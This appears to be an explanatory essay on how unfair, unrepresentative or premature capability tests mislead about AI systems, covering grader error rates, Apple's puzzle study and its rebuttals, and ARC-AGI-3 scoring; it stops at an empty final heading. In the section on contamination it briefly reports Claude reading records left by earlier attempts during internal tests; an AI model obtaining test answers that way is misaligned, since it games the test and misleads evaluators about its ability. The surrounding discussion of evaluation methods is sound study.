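# How unfair or unrepresentative tests mislead about what AI systems can do

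## What a capability test measures and how it can mislead

A capability test is meant to show what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Testers give the system a set of problems, score its answers and report the result, usually as a percentage. Most of these tests are now for large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Many of these models also work as agents, which means that they use software tools and take many steps on their own. A benchmark is a test with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues trace the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove used as the reference point for measuring elevations.

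Skill at programming or mathematics is what social scientists call a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. A test score is only evidence of that skill, and it depends on choices the testers made. A bad choice can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

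Developers act on these scores. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a post by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes accurate measurement as important for decisions about deployment and safety, including those under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will also help regulators decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. A developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs if its score is too low, and a hospital may give a model work it does badly if the score is too high.

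### One task from prompt to published score

Suppose the function that counts nights in a hotel's booking program returns one night too few whenever a stay includes 29 February. A tester copies the program and writes a prompt: "The program undercharges guests who stay over 29 February. Fix it." The prompt, the copied code and a condition for success make up one task. The tester collects 200 such tasks into a benchmark.

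The model cannot open files by itself, so it needs a harness, the software around the model during a test. In this case the harness passes on the prompt, lets the model read files and run code, stops it after 30 minutes and allows one attempt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the software that runs and scores a test from the software that lets a model act as an agent; "harness" covers both. The guide also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

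The number of attempts also matters, because a model's output varies from run to run. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, and in all three only about 42% of the time. A reader learns little from either figure without knowing whether the test required one success or three.

The grader decides whether an answer counts as correct. It may be an answer key, a person or another model. For the booking program, it is a set of hidden tests that call the repaired function with various dates. Suppose the model corrects the calculation but gives the function a clearer name, and the hidden tests look for the old name, although nothing in the prompt required it. The tests would then reject a correct repair, which is a false negative. Now suppose every date in the hidden tests falls in 2024. A repair that adds a night for 29 February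 2024 but not for 29 February 2028 would pass, which is a false positive. Anthropic describes a problem similar to the first in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it while the tests assumed a particular location.

The tester also wants a human baseline to compare with the model's score. Five programmers attempt the same repairs, a senior engineer checks their work by eye, and they get 80% right. How good this baseline is depends on who the five were, how long they had and whether they already knew the code. It also matters that a person graded the humans and a program graded the model. Similar differences in conditions occur in published work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions comparisons in which the human participants had instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the models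 got the questions without any of these.

Suppose the hidden tests accept the model's repair on 145 of the 200 tasks, which the results table lists as 72.5%. The abstract states that the model falls short of professional programmers, and a newspaper reports this as "AI cannot yet maintain software". The written conclusion is as much a part of the test as the tasks are, because it is the only part most people will see.

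### Capability and performance

A model's capability is what it can do under good conditions, while its performance is what it did in one test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it, and calls the underlying ability "competence". A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments with puppet shows they stare longer at objects that float without support, because they expect the objects to fall. They drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, and this hides what they know.

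Language models have their own constraints, such as the format of the prompt and how much text they can take in at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model, one that has not been trained to follow instructions. The model cannot reply in the format a test requires, but it still assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

Performance can also exceed capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety, and argues that researchers who study language models almost always worry about the first case and seldom about the second. This criticism of how researchers interpret results seems fair, though scores that overstate capability are a real problem too.

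*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" rules out lucky guesses. The condition about trying means that a model's refusal to write a fraudulent email does not show that it is unable to write one. What counts as trying for a machine is open to dispute.

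Testers narrow the gap between capability and performance through elicitation, which means trying to get a model to do its best. They may rewrite the prompt, add tools, allow more attempts or train the model further. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as a guard against underestimating what models can do. It is harder to settle how much effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for listing sensible elicitation methods without evidence that they match the effort a malicious user would make.

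A flawed test or a restrictive harness can make a model look much less capable than it is. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic gives no breakdown of the gain, so it is unclear how much came from repairing the test and how much from changing the harness.

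### Why a success weighs more than a failure

When a system completes a task, it shows that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats demonstrated successes as a lower bound on capability, since the true level may be higher by an unknown amount. A failure does not set an upper bound, because lack of ability is only one possible cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes for a single failed item, such as an unlucky run, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads off the answer.

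This asymmetry holds only for a verified success. Someone has to check that the answer is correct and that the model did not bypass the ability being tested. Guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, although it won't produce a long working program. A more serious problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, warn that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and they suggest keeping some test items private. Answers can also leak during the test. In some internal tests, Anthropic caught Claude reading records that earlier attempts had left in the project's history. Because of such cases, *Agentic Large Language Models* argues that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. This is consistent with the lower-bound argument,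 provided that "success" means a correct result that the model worked out for itself.

Repeated failures can be good evidence that a model cannot do a task, but repetition alone is not enough. If a model had a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance of 100 independent failures in a row would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A hundred failures therefore make a 5% success rate very hard to believe under those exact conditions. The calculation does not apply to a different prompt or harness, and the attempts are not independent if one fault, such as too little computer memory, spoils them all. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

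Before concluding that a model lacks a capability, the tester has to rule out other explanations for its failure. A reference solution that passes the grader proves that the task is solvable. Transcripts, the full records of what the model did, can show whether the attempts failed because of the model's reasoning or because of the test setup. The tester can then vary the prompt, the tools and the time limit to see whether the failure persists. Firestone gives an example from animal research. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may simply be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since Nim failed even when speech was not required, Firestone thinks "we might feel safer" in concluding that the capacity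 is missing. Testers should not word their conclusions much more strongly than that.

In a few cases, it can be proved that a system lacks an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows that if a system cannot tell two inputs apart, and no single response is correct for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. For example, a program that shrinks every photograph until two road signs look identical will misread at least one of them, however much it is encouraged. The converse does not hold, since a system that can tell the signs apart may still misread them. No such proof is available for most abilities that people worry about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

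### What a faulty grader does to a score

The effect of grading errors is easy to calculate. Let c be the true solve rate, the share of tasks that the model really solves. Let n be the false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions that the grader marks wrong, and p the false-positive rate, the share of inadequate solutions that it marks right. Points come from correct solutions that the grader accepts and from inadequate ones that slip through:

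observed score = c(1 − n) + (1 − c)p

Suppose c = 0.9, n = 0.2 and p = 0.05. The first term is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the score is 72.5%. The booking benchmark could have these values. If so, the model solved 180 of the 200 tasks, but the hidden tests rejected 36 of its correct repairs and accepted one of its 20 incorrect ones, so it was credited with 145. The published comparison would then rank the model and the programmers in the wrong order, because the model solved 90% of the tasks and the programmers 80%.

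With the same two error rates, other models would score as follows.

| True solve rate | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 80% |

The last row matters most for strong models. When c = 1, the second term vanishes and the score is 1 − n, so a perfect model gets 80% and the test cannot show further progress. A score well above that ceiling would mean that the estimate of n was too high, or that the model had information about the grader's expectations that the prompt did not contain. The test also understates progress below the ceiling, showing a real gain of ten points as 7.5.

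The same grader inflates the scores of weak models. The two kinds of error cancel when a model's true accuracy c equals p/(n + p), which is 20% here, and any model below that point scores higher than its true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a more lenient grader, a language model with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%. With that grader, the errors cancel at 75%, and a model that solved nothing would score 30%.

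If the error rates are known, one can run the formula backwards:

c = (observed score − p) / (1 − n − p)

For the booking benchmark this gives (0.725 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.9. Lee and colleagues credit the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. However, n and p must be estimated, normally by having people re-mark a sample of answers by hand. For the lenient grader and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 hand-marked answers would narrow the uncertainty to a range ten points wide.

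The same correction may not suit every model, either. Suppose a second model solves only 80% of the booking tasks but happens to keep the old function names, so its false-negative rate is 5%. It scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% and ranks above the better model.

### Unfair, unrepresentative and premature

Besides correct marking, a test needs construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. According to Bean and colleagues, a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant to the claim that people base on it, or even misleading. Three terms help identify what has gone wrong in a given case.

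A test is *unfair* when it prevents a system from showing the ability being tested, or grades that ability wrongly. The hidden tests that accept only an old function name are unfair in this sense. So were several tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its own benchmark. By Anthropic's account, the model was told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass, so models were penalised for following the instructions. An agent can also be blocked, for example when it cannot buy a train ticket because a website requires proof that it is human. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that a person step in at such points if the aim is to find the upper limit of what the agent can do. This is practical for a handful of tasks but not for hundreds.

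A test is *unrepresentative* when its tasks differ from the work the conclusion is about, even if the marking is flawless. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score does not predict how well a model will calculate with large ones. The 200 booking repairs have a similar weakness as evidence about software maintenance, where much of the effort goes into finding out what is wrong and whether it is worth fixing.

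A conclusion is *premature* when it covers models or settings that the testers did not try. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical but typical study that gives medical cases to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, without tools or extended reasoning, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The result may be accurate for that model in that configuration, but readers of the abstract cannot tell that it covers nothing else. Gringras and Salahshoor add that a study of an outdated model may still be right about newer ones, since only a new test with a current model and better settings could settle that.

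## Apple's puzzle tests: impossible tasks and long answers

In June 2025 six Apple researchers reported that leading "reasoning models" could solve small logic puzzles but failed almost completely once the puzzles grew past a certain size. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) called the failure an accuracy collapse and suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

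The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took it as further evidence that even the newest models cannot reason reliably about problems unlike those they trained on. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the Apple paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped. Meanwhile, readers had noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution.

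### The puzzles and the scoring

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. Models scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants scored higher, which suggested that test problems had been in the models' training data. Puzzles also let testers raise the difficulty gradually while keeping the rules the same.

Apple's tests used four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping checkers into the single empty square. In Blocks World, the solver must rearrange stacked blocks into a given new order. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in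 a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Size at which accuracy had collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 moves for N disks | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 moves for N checkers of each colour | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
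| Blocks World | grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | 30 blocks |

Apple mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its reasoning mode, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reasoning model R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini where only the final answer mattered. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. None could run code. The model had to list every move, and a simulator then carried out the moves. One illegal move meant failure, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

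Shojaee and colleagues also found that the reasoning models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, although most of the token budget was still unused. Giving a model the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Puzzles with longer solutions were not always harder. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but could not solve the River Crossing puzzle with three actors and three agents, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

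### Six pairs and a boat for three

The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three. Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment on the paper.

When there are agents on both banks, every actor needs their own agent beside them, so each bank holds only complete pairs. At most three agents can make the first landing on the far bank, joining three actors already there, which leaves N − 3 pairs behind. Someone then has to row back. Unless all the agents return and undo the move, it has to be a complete pair, because anyone else would leave a pair split up. That makes N − 2 pairs on the near bank. From then on, the boat can only take one pair over and bring one pair back, with no gain, unless all the remaining agents cross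 together. They fit in the boat only if N − 2 is at most 3, so the puzzle can be solved with five pairs but not with six.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) give the general condition for the puzzle to have a solution. If the boat holds two or three people, N pairs can cross only if N is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of seats. If it holds four or more, any number of pairs can cross, because two pairs can go over and one can come back.

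Shojaee and colleagues had nevertheless scored every attempt at six or more pairs as a failure. Any solver, including a faultless computer program, would have "collapsed" at that point, so those scores gave no information about the models. They also had little effect on the overall result, because accuracy was already close to zero at three pairs. The revised paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs. It says that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" there and that four seats would suit the puzzle better, which only indirectly describes a task with no solution.

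Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the puzzle using only solvable versions, giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size with which the models Apple tested had failed. It also got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It struggled with four pairs and a three-person boat, and did worst with five pairs, the most that a boat of that size can get across.

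Their summary, that Apple's River Crossing failures "hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations", goes too far, since three pairs can cross and the models Apple tested still failed. The 100-pair result also needs careful reading, because that puzzle takes hardly any search. A fourth seat in the boat reduces it to one short routine, two pairs over and one pair back, repeated nearly a hundred times. But the solution still takes almost 200 correct crossings in a row, which is some evidence against the idea that these models break down once an answer gets long.

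### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's comment became popular mainly for another argument, that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write down. To move N disks, the solver moves the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

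Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, the list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token budget, but the list for 13 takes about 82,000 and exceeds it. Apple's original experiments went beyond 12 disks, so they included towers no model could have finished within the budget. Shojaee and colleagues also removed those. But the collapse began at around eight disks, where the list takes roughly 2,600 tokens.

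The first version of the comment closed this gap by wrongly assuming that a model writes out its complete list again after every move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers objected that the models don't do this. The second version moves that calculation to an appendix and accepts that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits". It also softens the wording. The original concluded that models "cannot output more tokens than" their limits permit, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025). In the revision, models "have some awareness of their own context limits", and the Tower of Hanoi tests "risk exceeding" those limits.

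The remaining argument is that the models stopped early of their own accord. Lawsen cites a Twitter user's rerun in which a model's output ended with a note about not making the answer too long. This probably explains some failures on tall towers. However, a list that was only cut short would contain no wrong moves, and Apple's simulator found wrong moves early in the lists. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023.

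Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" and answers of under 5,000 tokens, but admits he could not afford enough trials for a proper sample. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration by hand. Both sides have a point, because a model that can write the program has learned the procedure but may still be unable to carry it out by hand for 255 moves.

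A smaller complaint from Lawsen is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the grader accepted any legal one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so a model that followed the instructions would have attempted a harder problem than the grader required. The prompt in Apple's revised version asks only for a sequence of moves.

Claude Opus wrote most of the comment and was at first listed as an author. Lawsen later explained that he had meant it as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*). In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called it an "error-ridden joke" and held that Apple's findings still stood. He was right about the errors, but the comment's satirical intent doesn't affect whether six pairs can cross a river in a boat that holds three.

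### Small errors over a thousand moves

A model can get a long answer wrong even when it has plenty of room to write it out. If it gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets n moves in a row right with probability p^n. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model would get all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999^1023, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
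|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each column describes a model whose skill never changes, yet in the middle column the success rate falls from 77% to 2% as the tower grows by four disks, which looks like a collapse on a graph. A steep drop in the share of perfect answers is therefore poor evidence that anything in the model has suddenly failed.

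Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. For an even chance of success, that gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these improvements is less than one percentage point and would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

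However, the formula does not fit Apple's data very well. A first error at around move 50 implies an accuracy of roughly 98% per move. At that rate, a model would finish a five-disk tower only about half the time, but Claude nearly always finished it. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on the bigger towers. In some cases, Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with 12.

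A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, but this randomness doesn't fully explain the errors. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it did slightly worse. It failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had previously solved 18% of the time, because its most probable continuation led to a wrong move.

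Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks that required no planning. They gave models a list that matched common words to numbers, then named one word after another and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the open models in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, and it declined faster when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning.

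Models' tendency to copy their own earlier mistakes can't fully explain the results on Apple's puzzles. Reasoning models were largely immune to it, and Apple's measure stops at the first wrong move, before there is an earlier mistake to copy. Sinha and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without written reasoning, while R1 managed more than 100 in a single answer and GPT-5 more than 2,100. They conclude that Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning, since the models evidently had the plan and followed it for dozens of moves.

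Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps as part of reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. The distinction between planning and execution still affects what to expect next, because a model that cannot find a plan needs a different kind of help from one that loses its place while carrying one out.

### Solving the puzzles one step at a time

Asking for shorter answers did not stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from failing at Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went in loops. The tests used a single model and ten attempts per size, but they are strong evidence that output length doesn't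 explain all the failures.

Other researchers solved much larger versions of the same puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system sends a language model a separate request for each move and repeats it until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. It also discards responses that look suspicious.

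Voting, which picks the most common of several answers, works when mistakes are scattered. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple itself, measured the error rate of each step separately, with the solution strategy in the prompt. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. At that rate, a wrong answer is rarely the most common one, so voting usually removes it.

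In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models had no difficulty with most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. With 13 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 195 moves. A model that always gets 192 of them right, and gets each of the other three right 30% of the time, will solve the puzzle in only 2.7% of attempts (0.3³). Taking more votes on each move lowers that rate, because the wrong answer wins the vote on those three moves.

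On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to lose a checker when copying a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Apple had asked only for the moves, while Pushkin and Abbé also asked for the board after each move, so these copying errors are not exactly the errors Apple recorded. On Tower of Hanoi, the usual mistake was picking the wrong move, even though the prompt explained how to find the right one. The term "execution" covers both the copying errors and the wrong moves.

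Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to check whether several independent answers agree. If they don't, the model works out the next eight steps several times from the current position and the one before it, then takes a vote on the results. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping with 16 checkers of each colour (288 moves) in every run, and with 17 (323 moves) in 80% of runs. The models in Apple's study had collapsed at about 24 moves.

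This test differs from Apple's because the harness keeps track of the board between requests, so the model has less to remember, and because the model is given a strategy. It also takes many tokens: o4-mini used about seven million on one solution with 13 checkers of each colour. Still, the result shows that the models could do nearly all of the individual steps, and that much of the failure came from having to do them in one unbroken answer.

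### What is left of Apple's claim

The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine puzzles, including three of Apple's, to six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt declines, often of more than 50%, once the puzzles passed a certain size. They see this as a sign of brittle pattern matching, because they think a model that really reasoned would get worse gradually.

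That inference does not hold for the long puzzles. Utsho and colleagues themselves give the formula p^n for the chance of solving Tower of Hanoi, where p is the accuracy on each move and n is the number of moves. Under this formula, the success rate falls abruptly as the puzzles get longer, even if the accuracy on each move stays constant. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring how often individual moves are wrong, as Pushkin and Abbé did.

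Apple's best evidence of a real weakness in planning comes from the short puzzles in River Crossing, the same test that included the impossible tasks. Small slips cannot explain failure on a puzzle that takes 11 crossings, because the success rate drops below 5% only if accuracy per crossing is under about 76%. Claude typically broke a rule by the fourth crossing, so it had not lost its place in a long routine, and it had ample room to think. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with the same size of boat, which suggests that the weakness was specific to certain models.

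The failures at six or more pairs were artefacts, as were those on towers too tall for the token budget, but excluding them does not change the point of collapse. The models Apple tested did make early mistakes on solvable puzzles well within the token budget, even when given the procedure. But the evidence did not support the word "fundamental", because Shojaee and colleagues tested only a handful of models from early 2025, without tools, on four puzzles that they describe as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The newest models in the reruns date from late 2025, so the point at which a current model would fail is unknown.

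## ARC-AGI-3: the scoring rule, the human baseline and the model's memory

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks, released a collection of small puzzle games to measure how far AI still was from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to the abstract of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI models scored below 1%.

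By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. This was partly because models had improved a great deal in those six months. But the two March percentages also measured different things, and the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move.

### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, which shape they control or how to win. In ARC Prize's game ar25, for example, the player has to notice that when one shape moves left, another moves right by the same distance, as if in a mirror.

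Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, which random key presses sometimes complete. Later levels combine what the player has already learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, such as keys or flowers, to test reasoning rather than knowledge. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games online. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a prize competition.

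### How people got 100%

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and had about ten of them try each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two people independently finished every level. Games that fell short went back to their developers for changes. The 100% figure follows from this rule, because games that people failed to solve could not enter the benchmark.

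People do not finish every game they try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people played and finished each of the 25 public games. These counts add up to 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended with the game complete. All ten players finished the easiest game, r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, and leaving it out raises the completion rate only to 45%.

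Requiring only two of ten players to finish a game is a lenient test. If each player has a one-in-four chance of finishing, the chance that at least two of ten will finish is 1 − 0.75^10 − 10 × 0.25 × 0.75^9, or about 76%. A game that three in four people fail to finish would therefore usually be included.

The 42% probably understates what people can do. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, so they had little reason to persist with a hard game when they could try an easier one. Staff asked them to stop a game after 20 minutes, but half of the failed attempts lasted less than six. ARC Prize carefully says that the games are "100% solvable by humans", as shown by a small panel, but that number is misleading when placed next to a model's score.

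Testing a model by the same rule would mean letting it play each game ten times and counting the game as solvable if two attempts succeeded. ARC Prize instead gives each model a single run, according to its *Official Testing Policy*, and the percentage it reports is not the share of games solved.

### From moves to a percentage

A model's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it takes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes without a penalty. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains, each finished level earns

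level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

and an unfinished level earns nothing. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 counts twice, and so on. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Take a game with five levels, so that the weights add up to 15. A model finishes the first three levels, each with twice the baseline number of actions, and then gets stuck. Its score is

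(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 1.5 / 15 = 10%

The model finished three of the five levels, but a reader who sees "10%" is likely to think it completed a tenth of the game. The table shows the scores for other results.

| Levels finished (of 5) | At the baseline | Twice the actions | Five times the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 2.7% |
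| 5 | 100% | 25% | 4% |

A model could finish every level of every game and still score 25% if it took twice as many moves as the human baseline. ARC Prize wants to measure how quickly a system learns, so it penalises blind trial and error, and squaring widens the gap between a player who is nearly as efficient as a human and one who needs twice as many moves. Later levels count for more because a player can get through the early ones by luck. These are sensible choices for measuring learning efficiency, but the resulting score can't be compared with the share of games that at least two people finished.

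The formula made the models' results look worse, but they were poor to begin with. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. Even if each level it finished earned only that 4% minimum, GPT-5.5 finished at most about 11% of the levels, counted by weight. In the eight-level game ar25, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level and scored 0.15% for the game. It would have scored only 2.8% if it had played that level at the human pace.

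### Whose pace counts as human

At launch, the human baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median player's number, because luck had too much influence on the old baseline. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from taking the shortest route.

It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models, so the strict original baseline explained little of the gap.

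The median includes only people who finished the level, which leaves out everyone who had already given up. Only two of the 12 players finished the last level of sp80, which makes up 29% of the game's score. When the number of finishers is even, the rule uses the slower of the middle two, so the human baseline for that level comes from one person.

A chart in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, shows humans at 100%. That score requires finishing all the games at about the pace of the typical finisher, and most people don't finish. OpenAI later used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Claude Opus 4.8, then the record holder, scored 4.9% on the same games, according to the June posts quoted below. The gap between 48% and 5% is still very large, but it makes a much less dramatic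 headline than 100% against less than 1%.

ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. The formula in the paper limits the ratio of baseline to model actions to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of up to 132%. The paper's text, the scoring documentation and the April announcement all give a maximum of 115%, so the formula is probably misprinted. The difference can't affect a model that is slower than people. For a faster model, it changes how much a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another. If two levels counted equally and a model earned the maximum on one, it could use 8% more actions than the baseline on the other and still average 100% under the documentation, or 21% more under the paper's formula.

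### Playing without notes

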